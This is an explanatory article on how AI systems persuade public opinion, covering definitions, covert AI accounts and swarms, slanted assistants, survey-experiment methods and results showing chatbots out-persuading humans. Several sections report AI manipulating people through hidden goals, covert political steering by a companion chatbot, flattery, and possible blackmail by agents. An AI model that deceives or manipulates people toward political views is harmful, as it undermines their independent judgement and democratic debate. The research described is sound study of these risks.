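# Assessing AI persuasion of public opinion at scale

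## What AI persuasion of public opinion is

AI persuasion of public opinion occurs when artificial intelligence systems change what large numbers of people believe, prefer or do about publicly contested questions, such as a tax, a war or a candidate for office. It can be deliberate, as when a campaign instructs a chatbot to win votes. It may also happen without anyone intending it, when people ask an ordinary assistant political questions and its answers favour one side. Democracies depend on political persuasion, which has long included debates, advertisements and door-to-door canvassing. The newer element is software that can itself hold conversations with a great many people at once.

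### The technology in brief

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce, translate and summarise language. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build such a model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns a broad range of information. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves by training it further on chosen examples, or by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it towards the kind the raters prefer. The model's answers also depend on the prompt, which is the text it responds to, such as a user's question. The company or campaign that runs a chatbot normally adds its own prompt, which the user does not usually see, before the conversation starts.

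The output can become slanted at any of these stages. Writing a hidden prompt takes a minute and no technical skill. Post-training takes more time and skill, but people outside the big companies can do it too, because some developers publish models that anyone can download, retrain and run on their own computer. Training data can slant the answers even if nobody intended it to.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

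Persuasion means changing what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or by exploiting or bypassing their judgement, although philosophers disagree about where it begins. Coercion works by threats or by removing acceptable alternatives. A viewpoint is a position on a publicly contested question, and viewpoint neutrality requires a system or rule not to favour one side.

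Suppose a town plans to replace a row of parking spaces with a bus lane, and a woman collects signatures against it. If she shows a neighbour the council's traffic counts and explains what the lane would do to her shop, she is persuading him. If she tells him that the whole street has signed when only three people have, she is manipulating him. If she is also his landlord and hints that his lease depends on his signature, she is coercing him. Her opposition to the lane is a viewpoint in all three cases, and few people would expect her to be neutral about it, but they would expect neutrality from the town clerk who answers residents' questions about the plan.

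Some cases are harder to sort. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten tactics that one person might use to influence another, including guilt, nagging and exaggeration. Another is to make clear that he will withdraw his friendship if she makes the wrong choice, which is close to a threat. The entry also raises the possibility that a person can manipulate someone with accurate information by choosing what to include. For example, the woman with the petition might show only the traffic counts that support her case. This concern applies to language models, which can supply accurate facts for one side for as long as the other person keeps typing.

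Writers also differ on whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or an alternative to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and offers evidence that the other person can examine and reject. *Manipulation in politics*, by the philosopher Noggle (2021), instead classifies manipulation as a form of power distinct from persuasion, coercion and physical force. The broader definition of persuasion is more practical for research on public opinion, because a survey before and after a conversation can show that a view changed but cannot show by itself whether good reasons or tricks changed it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

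Coercion is distinct from persuasion under either usage. In *Coercion*, Kiener defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and notes that consent obtained this way is invalid. A chatbot that only talks has little to threaten anyone with. AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or buying things with little human oversight, could threaten more. Bengio and colleagues mention blackmail as one possibility.

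### Four routes to a public's views

The simplest way to use AI to persuade the public is to instruct a chatbot to argue for one side. A political party, company, government or research team picks a model, writes a prompt that sets the goal, and puts the chatbot on a website or in a messaging app. The prompt's writer controls the message only in outline, because the model composes each reply during the conversation. The prompt can also specify how the model should persuade. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model had a hidden goal in every chat. One set of instructions required it to use particular manipulative techniques, and another prohibited it from inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant.

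People can usually tell that such a chatbot is a machine, but they may not know that it favours one side. A page headed "Ask the Yes campaign" discloses both facts, while an "independent voter guide" with identical instructions discloses only that it is software. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot dialogues, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation largely by this kind of disclosure. Persuasion openly advocates a position that people can judge on its merits, while manipulation pursues an undisclosed aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By this definition, two chatbots could produce the same words and only one of them would be manipulative. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) imagines a subtler case, in which a companion chatbot that plays a romantic partner asks its user what she thought of the evening's political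 debate, then steers the talk towards doubts about one candidate's competence. She could not tell from the conversation whether a client had paid for that topic.

With covert accounts, an operator chooses the aim, sets up social media profiles with invented names and histories, and has a language model write their posts and replies. Readers don't know that software wrote the messages or who is behind them. The accounts can persuade through apparent popularity as well as argument. Burtell and Woodside describe astroturfing, the practice of posting in bulk so that an opinion looks more popular than it is. People tend to conform to the views around them, so a false impression of popularity can shift opinion even when no single post is convincing. Humans have run such accounts by hand for years, and automation makes them much cheaper.

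Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of a more capable form, in which cooperating AI agents imitate how human communities behave and adapt as they go. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which covers risks in Africa, defines "swarm" more strictly. The agents must keep partly stable identities or roles, act on shared information, adjust to feedback, and pursue a common objective with some autonomy. This definition excludes ordinary networks of automated accounts and campaigns run by people who use AI to write their posts, so AI-written text on a fake profile does not establish that a swarm exists.

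With a general assistant, the user starts the conversation. Someone looking for information might ask ChatGPT or a rival product what a rent cap would do and get an answer that gives more room to one side's reasons. Possibly nobody intended this. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) traces bias in AI systems to their training data, the design of their algorithms and the settings in which people use them. Control over the answer is therefore spread among the developer, who chooses the data and the post-training, the people who rate answers, and the user, whose wording also affects the response. A developer could also tilt the answers on purpose, and users could not easily tell the difference. Users know they are dealing with a machine but don't know that its answer favors one side, and they have less reason to be on guard than they would with a party's canvasser.

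Whether an unplanned lean in an AI assistant's answers counts as persuasion depends on whether persuasion requires intent. Burtell and Woodside drop that requirement for AI systems. They cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had never meant it to convince him of that. Dropping intent makes sense for public opinion, because a shift in views has consequences whether or not anyone intended it. But Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, so an unplanned lean could change many people's views without counting as manipulation under their definition. An assistant's answers may also favour one side without changing its users' opinions.

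AI persuasion is probably hardest to notice in tools that write or summarise text. A writing assistant suggests the next phrase of an email or a letter to a newspaper, and the person accepts, edits or ignores it, so the writer shares control of the text with whoever shaped the model. The suggestions can influence both the writer, whose own opinion may drift towards the suggested words, and the readers, who see only a human name at the bottom. Bengio and colleagues describe writing with AI suggestions as understudied. Summaries influence people through what they omit. Someone who reads five lines in place of a forty-page bill knows that software produced them but cannot see which clauses are missing. Every summary has to be selective, just as a surgeon has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the surgeon example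 to ask whether it is manipulative to choose the wording that will persuade the patient to agree.

In practice the routes overlap, and someone running fake profiles may well use an ordinary writing tool to do it. We should still distinguish them, because a remedy for one can be useless for another. For example, a "written by AI" label would be important information for someone reading a fake profile, but not for a chatbot user, who already knows that AI wrote the text.

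### What changes compared with broadcasting and canvassing

Before language models, anyone who wanted to move mass opinion had to choose between reaching many people and having a conversation with each of them. A television advertisement delivers one message to millions at a small cost per head, but it cannot answer a question. A canvasser can answer questions, respond to objections and drop an argument that is going badly, but she talks to only one household at a time. A million ten-minute conversations would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for more than eighty people, not counting travel between households.

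Language models make that choice much less necessary. In *Weaponising AI*, a commentary published by King's College London, Olejnik (2026) stresses that chatbot conversations cost little and can run in any language at any hour. He describes a hypothetical candidate in a tight local race who uses an AI system to discuss housing with voters on social media. After a short exchange, the system detects that one voter cares more about schools than about transit, and it adjusts its housing argument to fit. The voter volunteers this preference during the conversation, whereas an advertiser would have had to guess it in advance from data about the voter.

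AI persuasion can also be more uniform than canvassing by people. Among a thousand canvassers, some go off script, some are bad at the job, and some privately doubt the policy, but these differences partly cancel out. The users of a popular assistant, who may number in the millions, all talk to the same model or a few closely related ones. If the model favors one side, a similar bias can appear across many conversations, and a single change to the hidden prompt or the post-training can alter all of them at once. These conversations are also private, so a political party cannot see what a chatbot told voters and respond the next day, as it can with an opponent's advertisement.

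Burtell and Woodside worry about what follows from this. Ideas used to spread from person to person, but a system in direct contact with millions of people might change mass opinion quickly, and political institutions may not be ready for that. This projection is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing a persuasive message often costs more than producing it. People who hear competing views may be harder to persuade. Schroeder and colleagues, who are alarmed about AI swarms, also mention growing public scepticism towards unverified content.

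It is also unclear who would gain. Burtell and Woodside expected persuasive power to shift towards those with AI experts, money and personal data. Olejnik expects every side in an election to be using these tools soon, so that access is roughly equal and the advantage depends on how skilfully each side uses them. He seems right about campaign chatbots and covert accounts, since anyone can download a capable model. His view fits general assistants much less well, because their developers control the model that the public already consults, and a political party cannot match that by running its own chatbot.

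### The questions in dispute

One of the three main questions in arguments about AI and public opinion is how large the influence is. How much a shift within one conversation tells us about a shift across an electorate depends on exposure (how many people receive the message) and on whether the change lasts. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, caution that a person can look persuaded and then go on behaving as before.

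Another question is when the influence is legitimate, and there are two competing standards. Non-coercion requires that people remain able to judge and to refuse, which rules out manipulation as well as threats. Neutrality requires that the system not favour a side, and it has several versions. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, bases it on approval from groups that disagree with each other, while *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that full neutrality is out of reach and looks for approximations. An openly partisan chatbot that argues honestly meets non-coercion but fails neutrality, while an assistant that gives both sides equal space could still violate non-coercion by flattering its users into leaving their judgement to it.

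Laws, the way developers build their models, and the rules of the platforms that carry the messages might limit this influence. One difficulty is targeting only manipulation. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against it will probably also restrict useful applications of AI, including educational ones, because a good tutor changes people's minds too.

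## How experiments measure a change of view

Most estimates of how far AI can move opinion come from randomised survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, ask what they think about an issue, let a chatbot argue with some of them, and ask again. The persuasive effect is the average difference in the final answers between people who heard the argument and a control group that did not. Small choices in this procedure, such as the scale people answer on or what the control group does, can change the result a good deal.

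### One experiment from start to finish

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 conversations, following steps typical of the field. In the three studies of political attitudes, each persuadee (the person whose view is measured) read one of ten policy stances on British politics and rated it on three scales from 0 to 100. The average of the three ratings is the baseline. It is less noisy than a single rating, because someone may answer 62 one day and 55 the next without having changed their mind.

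Software then assigned each person, on arrival, to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The assignment has to be random because people who seek out a political argument with a chatbot probably differ from people who avoid one, and comparing them would mix up those differences with the effect of the argument. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

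The two partners alternated typed messages for two to ten turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second. The median persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or a machine, and they disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not borrow text from an AI. Immediately after the conversation, the persuadee rated the stance again.

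In September 2026 the team invited everyone back, five to ten months after most of the attitude conversations, and 2,782 people from those three studies gave a third rating. Other teams have waited about a month to follow up. People who return may not be typical of the original participants, so Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the immediate effect for the returning group alone before comparing it with the later effect. They had preregistered the main studies but not the follow-up. Preregistering means publishing the planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers cannot choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

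### Why the control group chats too

If people who talk to the AI persuader move from an average score of 40 to 52, while the control group moves from 40 to 43, the persuasive effect is 9 points. The other 3 points of change would have happened anyway, perhaps because of a news story or because people reconsidered after being asked. Without a control group, the study would overestimate the effect as 12 points.

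Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control, in which the control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Both groups therefore spend a similar amount of time, do the same typing and have the same kind of fluent partner, so none of these can explain a difference between the groups. An active control also makes drop-out more even, since people who dislike chatting to strangers tend to leave both groups. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, instead showed their control group an unrelated video, which fills the time but does not reproduce the experience of a chat.

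A control group can show that AI persuades, but testing whether it persuades better than existing campaigns requires another group that receives real campaign material in the same experiment. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), a technical fault replaced an advertisement against a higher minimum wage with a blank page. The researchers moved the affected participants to the control group and used the advertisement's effect from the 2025 experiment instead. In that experiment, the advertisement had raised the share of people on its side by 9.7 percentage points, but the estimate fell to 5.9 points after they reweighted the older sample to resemble the new one. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, larger than both estimates, but the size of their lead depended heavily on the adjustment.

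### The estimating equation

Subtracting one group's average from the other's would give a valid estimate. A regression gives a more precise one. In slightly simplified notation, Hackenburg and colleagues used this equation for political attitudes:

*final = α + β · treatment + γ · baseline + issue + δ · attempt + persuader + persuadee + ε*

The main quantity is β, the average number of points that the treatment adds compared with the control conversation. If there are several treatments, each has its own β, and the AI's advantage over canvassers, for example, is the AI's β minus the canvassers' β. The constant α sets the starting level.

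The baseline term accounts for people's initial views, since those who agreed before will mostly agree afterwards. Randomisation already makes the groups comparable on average, so this term is included to reduce noise. Estimating γ is better than subtracting the first rating from the second, because extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle when people are asked again. The issue term gives each of the ten stances its own level, since some are more popular than others, and the attempt term counts how many conversations the persuadee had already had in the study.

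The persuader term is a random term, which means the model treats each persuader's skill as a small deviation from their group's average. It matters most when a few people hold many of the conversations. Nineteen professional canvassers held 975 of the attitude conversations, about fifty each. If one of them was unusually good, her skill affected all of her results, and counting those results as independent evidence about canvassers in general would make the estimate look too certain. The random term widens the margin of error to allow for this. The persuadee term does the same for people who took part more than once, and ε is the remaining unexplained variation.

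A simpler analysis is common when every persuader is a language model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people and mostly used ordinary regression that adjusted for baseline attitude.

### How many people it takes

Opinions vary far more between people than a conversation moves them, so these experiments have to be large. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model is more persuasive than its old one, and cares about any difference of 2 points or more. The number of people needed for each model is approximately

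*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²*

Here d is the difference to detect, 2 points, and σ is the residual standard deviation, the typical spread of final ratings after the regression accounts for baseline and issue, assumed to be 20 points. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided 5% test, which would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty if the models were equally persuasive. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which is a four in five chance of detecting a true 2-point difference. The experiment therefore needs about 1,570 people per model, or 3,140 in all.

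Detecting a 1-point difference instead of a 2-point one takes four times as many people, about 6,280 per model. The baseline question keeps these numbers down. If final ratings have a spread of 28 points and correlate at 0.7 with the baseline, adjusting for the baseline reduces the spread to 20 points. Without the adjustment, the 2-point test would need about 3,080 people per model.

Sampling error limits how well published rankings can separate models. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2026, with 12,988 participants, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for an immigration policy by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 raised it by 18.8. The standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically strays because of random sampling, were 1.4 and 1.3 points. The 3.6-point gap between the best and worst models is therefore near the limit of what the sample could distinguish.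 GPT-4.1, at 19.0, was practically level with Grok.

### Ten points are not ten per cent of voters

Researchers often report effects in "percentage points", meaning points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. An average shift of 10 percentage points does not show that one voter in ten changed sides. If 50 is the line between opposing and supporting, three imaginary groups of 100 people could each shift by an average of exactly 10 points, yet a different number of people could change sides in each group.

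| What happens | Average shift | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 30 to 40 | 10 points | 0 |
| Ten people move from 0 to 100, the rest stay put | 10 points | 10 |
| Everyone moves from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 100 |

The solution is to report both how far opinion moved on a scale and how much the share of supporters changed. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured agreement on five-point scales and also counted how many people expressed any support. In their first experiment, the chatbot moved an index of three immigration questions by 0.363 scale points, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale. On one of those questions, about college tuition, the share of supporters rose by about 13 percentage points. Some of these new supporters had been undecided rather than opposed.

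The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the second experiment, campaign advertisements beat the chatbot by a small but statistically significant amount on the five-point scale, but the share of supporters was practically the same for both. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026 that 48% of people who began as opponents and talked to an AI ended up as supporters. This is a raw share, and some opponents in any control group will also switch to support when they answer a second time. None of these numbers measures votes, since people can support a policy and still vote against the party that proposes it.

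### Asking people what they find persuasive

Asking readers how persuasive a message seems is much easier than measuring whether it changed their views, because it requires no baseline or control group. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research methods, lists such ratings among the common substitutes for measuring actual attitude change and warns that a reader can rate a message highly and keep the same opinion. In 2025, Chen and colleagues criticised OpenAI for classing political persuasion by its o1 model as a medium risk mainly because of how persuasive raters thought the model's messages were. They argue that this kind of assessment could greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

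Some evidence supports using people's ratings of how effective a message is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes, after correction for measurement error. It concluded that the ratings are useful for planning campaigns. But *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that a correlation across individuals cannot show that the better-rated message is more effective.

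Suppose two leaflets argue for a bus lane. Among the readers of either leaflet, those who like buses will call it persuasive and will also support the lane, so ratings of persuasiveness will correlate with support. They would correlate even if everybody rated the glossier leaflet higher and it changed nobody's mind. A developer comparing two models needs to know which one changes more minds, so this objection to relying on ratings seems decisive for that purpose.

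Ratings given after a conversation are also hard to interpret. In a separate study of charitable giving, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people being persuaded about seven techniques their partner might have used, such as appeals to emotion or to anticipated regret. The AI scored higher than professional canvassers on all seven. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated their partner highly on every technique.

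### Other things that go wrong

In many early studies, people read a single AI-written text. This method is simpler to run than a live chat, but it probably understates how persuasive a chatbot can be, since a chatbot can answer objections. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models.

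Most participants in these studies come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The studies therefore measure effects on people who have already been reached and paid, and who, unlike most voters, have agreed to give their attention. In the 2025 experiments, participants had to stay for only two turns to earn their fee and stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have been interested, but they had already chosen to do a survey. Checking subgroups helps only partly. The AI's advantage over humans in the 2026 experiments was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups examined, by age, politics and so on, but all 49 consisted of people who sign up for online studies.

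Some participants may change their answers to please the researchers. After a chatbot has argued for a policy for 15 minutes, most people can guess what the study is about, and some may adjust their rating out of politeness. The active control doesn't correct for this, because its members have heard no such argument. Comparing two persuaders is safer, since the politeness should be similar for both and largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI conversations still had a small effect on ratings months later, and argue that mere politeness would hardly last that long. This is good evidence that the effect was not all politeness, but it doesn't show how much of the immediate shift was, because most of that shift had disappeared by then and real changes of mind fade too. Their charity study used a harder test, in which people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away.

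**Unequal drop-out.** If people annoyed by a persuader quit before the second rating, that persuader will seem more effective than it was. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched persuadees dropped out of each of the 2026 studies. In the first two, the groups with human persuaders lost more people than the AI and control groups did. The researchers used a method called Lee bounds to check how much this could have changed the results. Suppose 970 of 1,000 people finish with the AI and 940 of 1,000 finish with a human. The AI group then contains about 30 people whose counterparts in the human group left, but nobody knows which 30. The analyst removes the 30 highest final ratings from the AI group and recalculates the difference, then puts them back and repeats the calculation without the 30 lowest. The true difference should lie between the two results, provided that anyone who would stay with a human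 would also stay with the AI. In the actual data, the AI's advantage remained above zero even at the lower bound.

Hackenburg and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2025 by assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main findings still held. Follow-up surveys lose many more people. When Chen and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five weeks, 3,412 of the original 5,198 answered, so about a third were missing.

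### Replacing people with models

New models come out faster than anyone can run experiments on thousands of people, and some tests would be unethical to run on people. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the role of the person being persuaded, the judge or both. Most commonly, a language model either scores an argument or plays a person who reports an opinion before and after a conversation. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) gives each simulated person a personality, because different people may be persuaded by different things.

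Models are fairly good at predicting which of two arguments people will call more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model's choice matched the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while two individual raters agreed with each other 56% of the time. These results are still based on ratings and share their weaknesses.

Predicting whether someone will change their mind is much harder. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. They built 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one to the same post that had not. They then asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with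 50% for random guessing. They scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best was GPT-5.5, a recent model, so the models' age alone does not explain the failure.

The models' mistakes were systematic. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted far too many arguments and GLM-4.7 rejected too many, so the same chatbot would look persuasive or feeble depending on which model simulated the audience. Replies that brought in new material worked better on people, but the models more often accepted replies that stayed close to the original post. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the humans, so a panel of several models would not fix the problem. The test is severe in some respects, because predicting one person's reaction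 is harder than predicting an average, and people who invite strangers to change their minds are unusual. A simulated crowd might get the average right while getting most individuals wrong, but that would need separate evidence.

Automated benchmarks of persuasion do not agree with each other about which models are most persuasive. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom, but the average correlation was zero among the five most advanced models, which developers and regulators worry about most.

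Refusals explain part of this. The tests instruct a model to persuade, and a model that refuses scores zero, so a low score can mean that the model was unable or unwilling to persuade. In a test that required arguing for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. General ability explains another part. One test ranked the models in much the same order as standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following (a correlation of 0.90), so it may measure little that they don't. The choice of simulated person also mattered. In a test about eating less meat, models that ranked higher with one persona tended to rank lower with the other.

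Even if the tests had agreed, that would not have proved that they predict effects on people. Dementaviciute and colleagues report from their earlier review that automated scores match human judgements well in rating arguments, but have mixed results in predicting changes in belief or behaviour.

Automated prediction works better when the model is trained on measured opinion changes in real people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far each participant's opinion would move. They then used it in new conversations to choose the most promising of at least twelve possible replies at every turn. With open Llama models, this added 2.3 points to the effect on live participants, so the prediction model must have learned something true about what persuades people. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because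 their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The method also requires a large human experiment first, and its predictions may get worse when a new model argues in ways absent from the training conversations.

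## How persuasive AI is, and why

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the model that chose among candidate replies as part of a larger 2025 study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. They ran 19 language models on 707 British political issues and varied the models' size, training, instructions and the information they had about the user. On average, these combinations moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. Reading one 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved them 6 to 7 points. People gave both sets of ratings straight afterwards, and much of the change fades within months.

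The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025) calls AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive," based on these experiments and a study of three elections. This is a fair summary of the average effect, but the effect depended a good deal on how the researchers set up the model.

### Size, training and instructions

Larger models were more persuasive when all had the same conversational training. Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained open models of very different sizes on the same 100,000 sample dialogues, so that size was the main remaining difference. They measured size by effective compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's pre-training. Each tenfold increase in compute made models about 1.8 points more persuasive.

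This pattern did not hold among commercial models, whose developers post-train them in different and undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version led the older one by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2-point gain the overall trend predicts from a hundred times more compute than the largest models of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to post-training, since both versions are thought to be the same size, although only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed.

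People outside the big companies can get a similar gain from a small model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained two open Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This made almost no difference, perhaps because some of those conversations had succeeded due to a receptive listener rather than what the AI said. Choosing among candidate replies worked much better, raising the smaller Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

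A chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt, which told it only to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.3 points. The information prompt, which told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, did best and moved people 10.6 points. Two techniques with strong reputations did worse than the basic prompt. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing. The other was moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds. Both come from research on human persuaders, and the models may have carried them out badly.

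To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers used machine learning to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, training, prompt and personal data. People in these conversations moved 15.9 points on average, and those who were initially opposed moved 26.1. The algorithm made its prediction for each conversation without using that conversation's result, which guards against selecting conversations that did well by chance.

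### Elections, and a ban on facts

Many people have no firm opinion on a given policy, but most voters in a presidential election have already heard a lot about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion in this harder case, during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. In a further test, AI had a large effect on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

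Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose. The comparison with advertisements is weaker because Lin and colleagues took the advertisements' effects from earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues criticise this because those experiments had different participants and settings.

Lin and colleagues also found that the models relied on relevant facts and evidence, rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, to persuade people. To test whether the facts mattered, they forbade some of the chatbots to use any, and those chatbots were less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could also make the model worse at arguing in general. A fairer test would compare the ban on facts with an equally awkward restriction, such as a ban on examples.

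### Against campaign advertisements

In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a real advertisement in a single experiment that began in August 2025. Both argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee that US state colleges charge local residents. The advertisement raised the share of people who supported this by 13.5 percentage points. Four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points, and even the weakest of them, Grok 4, did better than the advertisement.

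The conversations were much longer than the advertisement, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The median conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot. The result therefore shows which treatment works better on people who have already agreed to complete it, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is more persuasive per minute than the video.

In November 2025 the team tested newer models on 6,157 more people, this time without advertisements. Each chatbot argued against whatever the person already believed. Compared with the control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error are wide and overlap, but Anthropic's model had also come first in the earlier experiment and xAI's had come last or nearly last, so the order is probably not just chance.

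### Against people

Human persuaders, who can respond to what someone says, are a better benchmark for AI than advertisements, which can't. For their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues sought out skilled persuaders. They ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 members of the public held 9,475 persuasive conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues that everyone argued about. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters earned more per conversation the better they did relative to the AI.

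| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research and some live practice | 8.3 |
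| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | The information prompt | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. They came back writing longer messages with more facts in them. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. (This lead is larger than the table implies, because the AI's figure there averages over three studies.)

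The researchers looked for individuals who were more persuasive than the AI, since averages could hide them, but found none. The best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's in those studies. Because a single persuader's results are noisy, the researchers adjusted each person's estimate towards the average of their group. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (coached debaters have two each) were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

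The AI's lead was also larger among people who initially supported the policy less, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue. The first difference may arise partly because someone who already rates a policy at 85 has little room to move up.

These results apply to strangers typing to each other. The experiments didn't test experienced salespeople or politicians, or persuaders the participants already knew. Many people would take political advice from a brother or a family doctor that they would ignore from a stranger. The human persuaders also couldn't paste text, and they couldn't type while they waited for a reply. These restrictions probably slowed them down.

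### Why earlier studies found a tie

A few years ago, AI seemed about as persuasive as people. A 2023 meta-analysis cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found no advantage for AI on average. In 2025, Chen and colleagues still found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements.

Better models are part of the explanation. The chatbot that was about as persuasive as advertisements ran on Claude 3.5. Chen and colleagues used four newer models in the experiment they began in August 2025, and all four were more persuasive than the advertisement on college tuition. Earlier work often used much older systems. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), for example, used models based on GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and tested fixed messages rather than conversations.

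A change of prompt is a less convincing explanation for the improvement between the two studies by Chen and colleagues. The later experiment included the information prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, but on the tuition question a plain instruction to persuade did just as well (21.0 points, compared with 19.6 for the information prompt). The prompt may well have mattered in other studies. A researcher in 2024 could reasonably have told a model to use moral reframing, but the model would have been less persuasive than it was with a better prompt.

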